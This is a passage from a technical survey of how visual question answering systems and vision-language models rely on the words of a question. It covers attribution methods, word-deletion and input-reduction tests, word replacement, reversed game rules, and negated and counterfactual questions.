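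VLMs also often write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of the input may affect the answer only through words the model has generated. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a police officer's cap was important. The relevant image patch ranked 164th of 176 when they counted only direct influence on the output, but 2nd when they included influence through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Counting only direct influence could also underrate a word in the question.

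Their own method, VTRACE, includes these indirect routes. They tested it against seven others on models that included Qwen3-VL. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but two of the older methods ranked no part of the picture among the ten most important tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the list. VTRACE ranked seven image patches in the top ten for the same answer.

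To check which method was more accurate, Yuan and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the original response became less likely. VTRACE did better than the older methods. But it balances picture and text more fairly partly by rescaling all the picture scores together. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the words, so it can't be used to decide whether "how" should rank above "dogs".

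Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, come closer to the earlier question about parts of speech. They used Shapley values to study six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The Shapley value of a word or video frame is the average change in the model's score for an answer when that word or frame is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words and frames. There are too many orders to try them all, so Pollard and Wray sampled 5,000 combinations for each question.

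Shapley values also sum to the total change, but they can divide it differently from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the whole path, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective.

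Pollard and Wray saw no obvious preference for nouns or verbs. Words specific to a dataset had high values, such as "cylinder" and "cube" in one and "left" and "right" in another. This differs from the pattern in the 2017 network, but the analysis combined words from the questions with words from the answer options, so "cube" may have scored high because it appeared in an option.

The question as a whole had little influence on the stronger models' answers. For VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the question accounted for 14% of the total attribution, the video for 30% and the answer options for 56%. Removing the question lowered accuracy only from 70% to 64%. LLaVA-Video scored 4 points higher without the question, though on the 50 questions tested that is a difference of two answers.

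These figures depend on the answer options as well as on the model. On another dataset, LVBench, VideoLLaMA3 lost 8 points when Pollard and Wray removed the question. After they added ten wrong answers taken from other questions, removing the question lowered its score by 18 points. With only a few options, a model can often pick the one that best matches the video without the question.

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, investigated where information from a video enters the text. They asked Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision to choose between two nearly identical Italian descriptions of a video, and blocked particular words from receiving information directly from the video. When the descriptions differed in a spatial detail, blocking the instruction changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL's choices, while blocking the first description changed 18%. Nouns were consistently among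 the most affected words in the descriptions.

The instruction's weak effect is unsurprising because the instruction was always "Choose the correct description" and never mentioned anything in the video. The experiment also measures what the words receive from the video, not how much they contribute to the answer. It suggests that these models use nouns to connect text with the video, but those nouns were in the answer options, and the models might handle a question such as "What color is the ball?" differently.

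## Deleting words until the question no longer makes sense

An attribution score is in effect a prediction of how much a system needs a word, and deleting the word tests that prediction directly. If the answer stays the same, there may be nothing to worry about, since nobody needs "the" in "What color is the flower?" It is more worrying if the answer stays the same when a person could no longer tell what the question was. Between 2016 and 2018, three groups of researchers deleted words from VQA questions, differing mainly in how they chose the words.

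### Cutting off the end

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh gave three systems the beginning of each question, adding words from none until the question was complete. They recorded how often a system's answer matched its answer to the full question, and how accurate it was. The table shows the results for half a question. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| System | Same answer as for the full question | Accuracy on full questions | Share of accuracy kept | Accuracy on half questions |
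|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 40% | 54.13% | 68% | about 37% |
| With attention | 49% | 57.02% | 74% | about 42% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 45% | 60.36% | 67% | about 40% |

The researchers concluded that VQA systems often "jump to conclusions", but in all three systems, the second half of the question changed the answer more often than not. The system without attention scored 24% from the picture alone. Adding the whole question raised its score by about 30 points, but adding only the first half raised it by 13, to 37%. A program that gives the most common answer for each kind of question scores about the same (37.54%, on a different part of the data). The system seems to have got little more from half a question than what kind of question it was.

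Some of the agreement is also easy to get. A system that guessed at random on yes/no questions would repeat its answer on half of them, or 19% of all questions. On yes/no questions, the system with attention was as accurate after the first few words as after the last, probably because the opening words often reveal the answer.

Early answers can come about in different ways. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the system without attention answered "umbrellas" after one word, then "shadow", then "kite". After "What type of surface", it gave the correct answer, "grass", and kept it to the end. A person looking at a man on a lawn might do the same. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", it answered "2" after "How many" and never changed, so it had settled on a number before the question named anything to count. For "Where is the light fixture in the photo?",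 it started with the correct answer, "bathroom", and ended with "window".

English questions usually start with words like "what" and "how" and name the object later, so cutting off the end makes it hard to tell a system that neglects nouns from one that neglects late words. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh avoided this problem in another test by deleting every word of one part of speech, wherever it stood. Deleting wh-words changed the most answers and deleting pronouns the fewest.

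The words that mattered most depended on the type of question. When the answer was neither yes/no nor a number, the systems with and without attention were both most sensitive to losing nouns. On yes/no questions they were most sensitive to losing adjectives, probably because many of these questions ask about a property, as in "Is the cup empty?" These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that VQA systems neglect nouns, but they show only that nouns affected the systems' output. A system can react to a noun without interpreting it correctly.

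### Keeping only a few words

Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by attribution, deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question in the validation set, and measured the accuracy of Kazemi and Elqursh's network. They repeated this with vocabularies ranging from zero to 5,305 words.

With a vocabulary of one word, "color", the network scored over 30.5%, more than half of its original accuracy. But it had already scored about 27% on empty questions, no more than it would have scored by always answering "yes".

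The whole increase must come from questions that contain "color", because every other question was still empty. If one question in ten contains the word, accuracy on those questions would have to rise by about 35 points to lift the overall score by 3.5. This is plausible, since "yes" is almost never the right answer to a question about color, and "color" with a picture of one large yellow flower is nearly a complete question. The result shows that one word is often enough for one type of question, but not that the network ignores all but one word of other types of question.

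Accuracy increased almost steadily as the vocabulary grew, so the less prominent words were useful too. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that their test explains the earlier results with partial questions, because several of the top words usually come at the beginning. One advantage of their test is that it keeps a word like "color", which often comes in the middle. But it uses one ranking for the whole dataset, so it can't find the words that a particular question could lose.

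Deleting words with little content, such as "in", "at" and "the", from questions lowered the accuracy of Neural Programmer, a system that answers questions about tables, from 33.5% to 28.5%. A person could usually understand the questions without most of these words, so the system relied on them too much.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, searched each question separately for the shortest remnant that would still produce the same answer. Their method, input reduction, starts by measuring each word's importance by occlusion:

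g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to its original answer y when the question is x, and x₋ᵢ is the question without its i-th word. The program deletes the least important word and checks the answer. If the answer is the same, it measures the importance of the remaining words again and deletes another. It stops when any further deletion would change the answer. Running the network once for every word is slow, so Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the gradient, and this selected the same words in their experiments.

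The program has to measure each remaining word's importance again after every deletion because the ranking can change abruptly. One text-based system in the study answered "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" from a paragraph about the contest. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although the program had deleted only one minor word.

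Always deleting the least important word may not leave the shortest question, so Feng and colleagues added a beam search. At each step, it considers several of the least important words for deletion, and it follows more than one shortened question at a time. It considers max(1, min(5, L − 3)) words, where L is the question's current length. This gives five words when eight or more are left, three when six are left, and one when four or fewer are left.

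They applied the method to the same kind of network that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested. For a picture of a flower, the method reduced "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", and the network still answered "yellow". The network's confidence was high both before and after the reduction, although the paper gives two different pairs of figures (0.827 before and 0.819 after in one place, 0.847 and 0.918 in another).

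In this example, "color" was one of the words that could be deleted without changing the network's answer, even though it was the top word in the vocabulary test. The two findings are compatible because the vocabulary test measures whether a word is enough to produce an answer, while the deletion test measures whether it is necessary. If "color" and "flower" each lead to "yellow" when combined with the picture, the network can answer with either one, so neither is necessary.

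The method shortened VQA questions to 2.30 words on average, and many to a single word, while the network's confidence tended to rise slightly. Its accuracy did not change, but only because the method requires the answer to stay the same.

A short remnant is weak evidence by itself, because a search that tries many remnants will sometimes find one that gives the original answer by luck, especially when the answer is "yes". The experiment is informative because Feng and colleagues also tested people on 200 questions that the network had answered correctly. Workers who saw the pictures with the original questions scored 76.11%, while a separate group who saw them with the shortened questions scored 40.60%. The search had therefore deleted something that people needed from at least a third of the questions.

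This comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the search kept whatever words preserved the network's answer. A search that preserved people's answers might have shortened the same question to "flower color?" The people who saw the shortened questions were also more than half as accurate as the first group, so many of those questions were still useful.

In another test, workers saw the original question with two shortened versions, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random. For VQA, they preferred the input reduction version in 61.60% of cases. Feng and colleagues describe the choice across their three tasks as almost fifty-fifty, but for VQA the questions shortened by input reduction seem to have made a little more sense than the random ones.

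### Retraining the network to be uncertain

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training never teaches a network to be unsure about "flower?", so they trained it further on a mixture of normal questions x and shortened ones x̃, to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers to normal questions. H is entropy, which is highest when the network assigns every answer the same probability, so the second sum rewards uncertainty about the shortened questions. The constant λ sets the balance between the two and was 0.0001 for VQA.

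The retraining lowered accuracy only slightly, from 61.61% to 61.54%. When Feng and colleagues ran input reduction again, the flower question stopped at "What color is flower?" On average, though, the reduced questions grew only from 2.30 to 2.87 words. People's accuracy on them rose from 40.60% to 51.85%, but people preferred them to random deletions about as often as before (61.88%, compared with 61.60%). Retraining worked much better on questions about a paragraph, where the average reduced length rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words.

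A network could meet the new objective by becoming unsure about any short input. This is probably not all that happened, because Feng and colleagues also retrained their systems on questions randomly cut to the same lengths, and the remnants did not improve. Still, a network can become less sure about "flower?" without making better use of "color" in the full question, and the unchanged accuracy provides no evidence of better use.

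Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, give a further reason for doubt. Working with text, they found that penalising overconfidence on such remnants improved neither performance on new kinds of data nor resistance to misleading inputs. Remnants produced with one system also worked on systems with a different design or different training data, and did so much better than other questions of the same length. The remnants therefore can't just be quirks of one network, and they seem to preserve something that many systems use, even if people can't see what it is.

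### Redundant, ignored or impossible to object to

A system can keep its answer after a deletion for at least three reasons. The word may have been redundant, so that what remains still determines the answer. The system may have been ignoring the word. Or it may have used the word, but it has to answer even without it, and its best guess is the same answer.

In one example from Feng and colleagues' text experiments, a paragraph says that one football team, the Panthers, practised at San Jose State and another, the Broncos, at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first, and the system still answered "Stanford University", with its confidence rising from 0.90 to 0.92. Without "Broncos", nobody can tell which team the question is about. A system that ignores team names would behave this way, but so might one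 that reads them and picks a likely place when the question doesn't name a team.

Asking about the Panthers instead would distinguish these two cases. A system that doesn't use the team name would still answer "Stanford University", while one that uses it would switch to San Jose State. Deletion can't provide this evidence because it leaves a question with no correct answer. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

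| Explanation | People given the shortened question | System given a different word, so that the correct answer changes | System that is able to decline, given the shortened question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word was redundant | Still answer correctly | Changes its answer | Still answers |
| The system ignores the word | Often fail | Keeps its answer | Still answers |
| The system cannot object | Often fail | Changes its answer | Declines |

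A human control like Feng and colleagues' can show that a word was not redundant, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations. If people can answer the question without the word, the system may still have been ignoring it, and ignoring words that are usually redundant in the training data would do little harm to its accuracy.

Ordinary language is often redundant. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that, on average, 61% of the tokens in natural prompts of about 39 tokens could be removed without changing how a language model continued the text. The easiest to remove were common function words and punctuation. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) found that most models performed as well on four language tasks with 20% of the prompt removed, and notes that people can often understand telegraphic text too. A system that gives the same answer after half the question is deleted may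 therefore be correct to do so, if the remaining words still convey what was asked.

The third explanation is easiest to test with a system that has learned to decline to answer. Halbe tested Pythia, a VQA system trained on VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from blind people. Many of the questions can't be answered because the photograph is unsuitable, so "unanswerable" is often the correct response. Halbe deleted the less important words from each question, as Feng and colleagues had done, but allowed the answer to change. With around half of the words gone, Pythia answered "unanswerable" to 72% of the questions, and Halbe concluded that it was fairly robust.

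Pythia already answered "unanswerable" to 58% of the unaltered questions, so the deletions account for only part of the figure. If all of those answers stayed the same, about a third of the other questions switched to "unanswerable". Accuracy fell from 53% to about 46%, compared with 35.43% for empty questions.

It's also unclear whether Pythia declined because information was missing. When Halbe left the questions intact and put "guide me on this" in front of them, the share of "unanswerable" responses rose to 74.28%, slightly more than after deleting half the words. Pythia may have given this answer whenever a question looked unfamiliar. The study still gives some support to the third explanation, since a system that could decline did so more often when words were missing. A proper test would also check that the system keeps answering when the deleted words are redundant.

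### Deletion tests on current models

Researchers have published few deletion tests on the VLMs of 2025 and 2026, and apparently none that repeats input reduction. The closest test is probably in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote questions in Polish about pictures related to Polish culture, then deleted the whole question but kept the picture and, for multiple-choice questions, the answer options.

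GPT-5.4's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 62.52% to 47.74%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 61.28% to 53.03%. These scores are far above the 0.38% expected from random guessing, since a model had to choose the right option in every rotation of the list. While building the dataset, Kołos and colleagues had also revised questions that models often got right without seeing the question text. They suggest that some options fit the picture better than others.

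The results for other formats were very different. On yes/no questions, the six models tested this way dropped to between 45% and 53%, about what guessing would give. On open-ended questions they scored zero, as people presumably would if they had to guess what someone wanted to know about a picture. The multiple-choice scores are therefore better evidence about the options than about whether the models read questions. Because the whole question was missing, the test can't show which words mattered.

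Yuan and colleagues removed individual words from questions to vision-language models, but only to compare attribution methods. They replaced the words with padding and kept the model's written reasoning fixed. If the reasoning repeated a word from the question, such as "flower", that word remained in the reasoning after they removed it from the question.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested language models without pictures, deleting words by part of speech. The mildest setting removes words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and would turn the flower question into "What color is flower?" The next keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers ("color is flower"), and the third keeps only nouns and numbers ("color flower"). Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell as more words were deleted, in the worst cases to below 10%.

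These models clearly depend on more than a word or two. But the tasks included arithmetic problems, in which a preposition can determine the calculation, and none had a picture to suggest an answer. Adeyemi and colleagues also deleted words by a fixed rule, whereas input reduction searches for the words whose removal affects the model's prediction least. We therefore can't tell from their results whether such a search could cut a question to two words without changing a current model's answer.

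In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) added words instead of deleting them. They collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities, and rewrote each one to spell out what the person had left unsaid. For example, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" became a question that names the video game and the quest. The rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%.

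The added words evidently influenced the answers, but many of them supplied facts, such as the name of the game, that the model would otherwise have had to recognise in the picture. The improvement therefore came partly from better use of the question and partly from less need to interpret the picture.

Repeating input reduction on a VLM would also require a new way to judge the result. A VLM shown a picture of a flower and asked only "flower?" could sensibly reply "Yes, a yellow one". That reply contains the original answer, "yellow", but it wouldn't show that the model ignores the word "color". The model could also ask what the person wants to know. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a visual question lacks necessary context and, if so, asks for it. Asking one clarifying question substantially improved the system's accuracy on ambiguous questions. Models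 that answer such questions directly tend to be confident and wrong.

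## Changing the question so that its correct answer changes

Replacing a word avoids the main problem with deleting one, as long as the new question has a different correct answer. If a picture contains a red ball and a brown bat, a system that answers "red" to both "What color is the ball?" and "What color is the bat?" has made a mistake, whether or not it can decline to answer. The best-known replacement test on VQA did not meet this condition.

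### Replacing the subject

Mudrakarta and colleagues took the questions that Kazemi and Elqursh's network had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each with a word that consistently received low attribution. They did this with ten words ("fits", "childhood", "copyrights", "mornings", "disorder", "importance", "topless", "critter", "jumper" and "tweet"). On average, the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the altered questions.

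Keeping the answer is sometimes a mistake, since "What color is the childhood?" should not get the same answer as "What color is the flower?" But it is sometimes reasonable, so the figure is not the share of questions on which the network was at fault. "Critter" is a fair description of a dog, so replacing "dog" with "critter" need not change the answer. And if the correct answer to "Is the dog wearing a hat?" was "no", then "no" is also a sensible answer to "Is the tweet wearing a hat?" Mudrakarta and colleagues did not count how many such cases there were.

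Many of the other altered questions have no correct answer, but the network had to answer them anyway. A person who had to name the color of the childhood in a picture of a yellow flower might well say "yellow" too. The study has no human comparison like the one Feng and colleagues made for shortened questions, so we don't know how far below 75.6% the figure for people would be.

The choice of words probably raised the figure as well. Mudrakarta and colleagues picked words that had little influence on the network, and people seldom ask about copyrights or mornings in everyday photographs. The network therefore probably had no useful vectors for these words. The result doesn't show how the network would have handled a familiar subject such as "bat".

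### Shuffling the words or asking an unrelated question

Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022), in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*, made larger changes to the questions they gave ViLBERT, a 2019 system that processes the question and the picture separately but lets each influence the other through attention. ViLBERT scored 76.57% with normal questions and 60.2% when they shuffled the words, so that "What color is the floor?" might become "Is color floor what the?" It scored 10.8% when they paired each picture with a question about something else.

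The last score seems to measure how often the answer to the unrelated question matched the answer to the original one. If so, a system that uses the question should score low. ViLBERT was clearly not answering from the picture alone. The score for shuffled questions is harder to interpret. Most people could work out what "Is color floor what the?" means, so a correct answer to it doesn't show that ViLBERT disregarded the wording, and the 16-point drop shows that word order affected its answers.

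Sikarwar and Kreiman mainly studied which parts of the picture receive the model's attention. They compared the model's attention maps with human ones from an earlier study, in which people had to sharpen parts of a blurred picture to answer a question. Shuffling the words of the question hardly changed how similar the maps were. In the floor example, the correlation between the two maps was 0.548 with the normal question and 0.556 with the shuffled one, but 0.02 when the question was "Is this singles or doubles?" Deleting nouns reduced the similarity more than deleting any other part of speech. Sikarwar and Kreiman concluded that keywords direct the model's attention and that the meaning of the question has little influence on it.

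That conclusion goes a bit too far, because the right place to look often doesn't depend on word order. "Is the dog chasing the cat?" and "Is the cat chasing the dog?" both require looking at the two animals. The maps also average attention across all the words in a question, which hides any change in which word is linked to which part of the picture.

A better test of word order uses two sentences with the same words but different meanings. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether four models could match a picture to the correct one of two captions. BLIP assigned 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse" over "the horse is eating the grass". On captions that described a relation between two objects, most of the models scored near or below chance.

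Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame such models' training, which is mostly matching pictures with their captions. A model can usually find the right caption without using word order, since few other captions mention both a horse and grass. But their experiment tested caption matching, and the result may not carry over to a VLM built on a language model, which has also learned from a lot of text in which word order matters.

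### The same board under a reversed rule

Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, designed a test for VLMs in which the picture stays the same and the correct answer always changes. The pictures show 300 finished games each of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, with no draws. The prompt states the rule without naming the game, then asks who won or who lost. Half the prompts give the usual rule, for example that the player with more pieces wins. The other half reverse it, so that the player with fewer pieces wins, or the player who gets three in a row loses.

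Alam tested fourteen VLMs, taking each model's most probable answer, so random variation between runs can't explain the results. There are only two players, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the winner or loser | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| Neutral labels instead of "winner" and "loser" | 65.4 | 63.1 |
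| The same labels, defined as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2 | 53.5 |
| Asks directly about the board | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| Asks for the winner or loser, with the board typed out as text | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Asks for the winner or loser, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| Neutral labels, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Defined labels, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.5 | 77.3 |

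When Alam asked the models directly who had more pieces or who had completed a line, they were right only about 70% of the time. But misreading the boards can't explain the 14.6-point gap between the two rules, because the boards were identical. Typing out the board, which removes the need to see anything, still left a gap of 10.6 points.

Molmo2-4B, a small open model, scored 65.1% on Reversi under the usual rule and 22.2% under the reversed one. A model that could not see the pieces would score about 50% under both. Under the reversed rule, Molmo2-4B picked the wrong player nearly four times out of five, which it could hardly do without some information about who had more pieces. It apparently saw the board and applied the usual rule, although the prompt stated a different one.

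The gap shrinks to 2.3 points when the prompts use neutral labels. In these prompts, the player with fewer pieces "is KAP", the other player "is POM", and the question is "Who is the KAP?" The board is the same and the condition is just as complicated. Adding that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one brings the gap back to 12.7 points. The models can therefore follow the stated condition fairly well when the label has no meaning, but they tend to apply the usual rule for winning when the label means winning. Alam calls this semantic fixation, after the human habit of sticking with a familiar solution when another would work as well.

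Changing the pictures made much less difference. Replacing the usual playing pieces with random letters left a gap of about 13 points, as did a checkerboard background.

The scores also allow a rough estimate of how often the models followed the reversed rule. Suppose a model picks the right player with probability p when it applies the correct rule, and follows the reversed rule in a share r of cases. In the remaining cases it applies the usual rule, so it is right only when it has made a mistake about the board. Its accuracy under the reversed rule is then

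r p + (1 − r)(1 − p)

If p is 67.1%, an accuracy of 52.5% gives r = 0.57. With step-by-step reasoning, p is 85.0% and r rises to 0.84. The accuracy gap between the two rules fell only from 14.6 to 10.9 points, which understates how much reasoning helped the models follow the changed rule. These estimates of r are rough because they pool fourteen models and assume that all errors under the usual rule are errors about the board.

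Newer models narrowed the gap. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% under the usual rule and 63.2% under the reversed one, while GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4%. By the same estimate, GPT-4.1 followed the reversed rule about 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 85%. GPT-5.2 did best on Reversi, scoring 95.7% under the usual rule and 91.0% under the reversed one, but on Dots and Boxes its score fell from 93.7% to 75.7%.

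Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better under the reversed rule, scoring 71.7% compared with 66.8% under the usual one. The difference comes mostly from Connect Four, where it scored 86.7% under the reversed rule and 53.0% under the usual one. Averaged over the other three games, it scored about 67% under the reversed rule and 71% under the usual one, so it is not much of an exception. It is unclear why it did so badly at ordinary Connect Four.

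Giving the ten open models the rule before the picture widened the gap from 13.2 to 21.4 points, although knowing what to look for might be expected to help. The order made little difference when the models reasoned step by step.

Alam also tried to fix the problem through training. Training two small Qwen models on one rule improved their accuracy on new boards under that rule but lowered it under the other. The models had learned to name a winner without checking which rule the prompt gave. Training on both rules in tic-tac-toe and Reversi worked better, and it also improved results under both rules in the two other games.

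In a related test, *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) keeps the picture and the question the same and changes only the instruction, having models answer once from the picture and once from what they already know. An example counts as correct only if both answers are right. Training on such examples improved every model in the study.

Alam's second experiment used pictures that break an expectation, such as an animal with an unusual number of legs. Turning the animal pictures upside down and asking the model to count "ITEMs", with one ITEM defined as one visible leg, raised average accuracy from 3.6% to 22.2%. This suggests that familiar words and views encourage familiar answers outside board games too. But the surprising fact here is in the picture, so this experiment is weaker evidence of how models read questions than the reversed board game is.

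### Negated questions

A shorter way to change the correct answer is to add "not". Systems that match captions to pictures handle negation very badly. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used model of this type, chose the right one of four captions 69.1% of the time when that caption described something present. When the right caption only said that something was absent, CLIP chose it 6.8% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. CLIP reduces the whole caption to one vector and measures how well it fits the picture, so a caption that says there is no toaster still tends to match pictures of toasters.

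VLMs that answer questions do better with negation, but they also have trouble with it. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions from existing datasets, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two options, and negating the question switched which one was correct. The accuracy of twenty open models fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points on the negated questions. Qwen2-VL-72B, the most accurate on the original questions, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%.

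The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and scored 89%. Most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge. They knew what the test was about, and someone who didn't might assume that "Who did not write this book?" was a slip, although the two options make the intended meaning fairly clear.

With two options, a model that always ignored "not" would get every negated question wrong if it could answer the original. Qwen2-VL-72B would have scored about 8% on the negated questions if it had done this. The estimate from the board games gives r = 0.77, meaning that the model took account of "not" in roughly three quarters of cases. Molmo-1B scored 80.7% on the original questions and 32.2% on the negated ones, which gives r = 0.21. It seems to have answered most negated questions as if "not" were missing.

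Larger models were not always better at negated questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues noticed a hint of a U-shaped pattern, in which accuracy first falls and then rises as models grow. They suggest that a model that overlooks "not" does worse on negated questions as it gets better at the original ones, because it more often gives the original answer, which is now wrong. The formula also predicts this decline whenever r is below one half.

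But it doesn't fit their clearest example very well. The Cambrian models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters scored 55.7%, 50.3% and 59.9% on negated questions. The first two scored almost the same on the original questions (83.8% and 83.6%), so the larger one must have handled "not" less well. Size was probably not the only difference between them.

Newer models have closed part of the gap. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) ran the same test on later models in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.6%, compared with 57.2% for the similarly sized Qwen2-VL-7B in the earlier study, and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 73.2%. Models with about 8 billion parameters now do roughly as well as one with 72 billion did before. The smallest models have not improved similarly. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 51.0%, slightly below its predecessor's 53.4%.

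The improvement may also depend on the word "not" itself. Cai and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without". Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 50.45% on these, and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 60.57%.

Their remedy is to precede the question with a general description of it, such as "What [X] is not [Y]", and a sentence of advice on answering questions of that type. This raised the average accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models on NegVQA from 69.6% to 77.0%. Advice written for a randomly chosen type of question still raised it to 74.2%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the advice matching the question. Perhaps even mismatched advice signalled that the obvious answer was wrong. The models had evidently extracted enough information from the pictures to answer some of the questions they got wrong without the advice.

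### What happens when a model repeats its answer

A negated question with two answer options is easy to grade, but the options also help the model, because rejecting one leaves only the other. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions without options, such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" If the shirt is blue, any other color is correct. They counted how often a model changed its answer when the question was negated, using only cases where its original answer was correct.

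GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer on 38.6% of the negated questions from one visual dataset and 42.9% of those from another. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 26.3% and 31.4%, and Gemma 3-27B, an open model, on 22.5% and 27.5%. These rates are high for such a simple change. Some of the repeated answers may be a reaction to an odd question, because a person might also assume that "not" was a mistake and answer the original question.

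Unlike most, the experiment also examined what happens inside a model when it repeats an answer. In Gemma 3-12B, the word "not" makes parts of the network that normally retrieve the original answer less active, and leads other parts to favor answers of the right type (such as colors) or a particular alternative. If the combined effect is strong enough, the model names a different color.

When the model repeated its original answer, "not" still had an effect, but one too weak to change the answer. One attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words, normally gave 36.3% of its attention to the words that determine the original answer. In successful cases, "not" cut this to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, the share still fell, from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the change that "not" caused in certain neurons altered about 41% of the repeated answers.

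This is a case of overstability in which the model did not ignore the word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports something similar for six language models tested without pictures, which registered the negation in more than 95% of prompts but answered negated prompts much less accurately than ordinary ones. Yoon and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in. Repeating an answer is a mistake whether or not the model registered the word, but the remedy may be different.

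Based on this finding, Yoon and colleagues designed a training method that requires a larger change in the model's preferences when the model was more confident in its original answer. They trained Gemma 3-12B on negated factual questions without pictures, then tested it on five other datasets, including the two visual ones. The share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%.

The comparison with other training methods shows why counting changed answers isn't enough. Direct preference optimization, a standard method, changed 99.2% of the answers, but only about half of the new answers were of the right type. If a model answered "Tuesday" to "What color is the shirt not?", that would still count as a changed answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers kept the type right but made the model rely on a few answers, so it did badly whenever one of those was the answer to avoid.

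### Counterfactual questions

Adding a condition to a question can also change its correct answer. In *What If the TV Was Off?*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023) took questions from VQA 2.0 and added conditions that weren't true of the picture. If a picture shows some cats in a room and another on a television screen, "How many cats would there be if the TV was off?" has a different answer from "How many cats are there?" ChatGPT wrote most of the new questions, and people checked them against the pictures.

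The 3,144 questions fall into three groups. Some change a count directly ("if two cats were removed"), some change it indirectly, as with the television, and the rest are yes/no questions such as "Would the cat be asleep if it was woken up?" The table shows percent accuracy on the original and counterfactual questions. GPT-4V answered only a tenth of the questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

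| Model | Direct change to a count | Indirect change to a count | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62.0 → 41.0 | 66.4 → 41.2 | 88.0 → 60.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1 → 30.7 | 69.2 → 29.4 | 88.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-4V | 50.4 → 14.6 | 56.8 → 40.7 | 65.9 → 48.0 |

These drops are large, but they don't all come from misreading the question. A model can understand "if two cats were removed" and still subtract wrongly. Giving the original count would suggest that a model had ignored the condition, but the accuracy figures don't show how often this happened.

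The yes/no questions are a bit more informative, because the researchers usually chose a condition that reverses the answer. If LLaVA-1.5-13B had ignored the conditions, it would have scored roughly 12%, so its score of 60.7% means it often took them into account. But some of these questions can be answered without the picture. If someone has woken a cat up, for example, it is not asleep, whatever the picture shows. This may be why BLIP2, an older model, lost only 2.7 points on the yes/no questions but more than 11 on each kind of counting question.

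Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also generated 3,000 puzzles about flowers and dots, with four options each. The three models they report scored between 16.7% and 26.9% on the original puzzles, about what guessing would give or less. Adding a condition changed the scores little, but we can't tell from this whether the models understood the condition, because changing a question only tests understanding if the model can answer the original.

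Asking 2023 models to think step by step did not help. LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 41.0% to 41.7% on the direct counting questions, and InstructBLIP-13B fell from 41.7% to 34.2%. In Alam's experiment three years later, the same kind of prompt raised the average under the reversed rule from 52.5% to 74.1%. The tasks differ, but newer models seem much better at using written reasoning to handle an unfamiliar condition.

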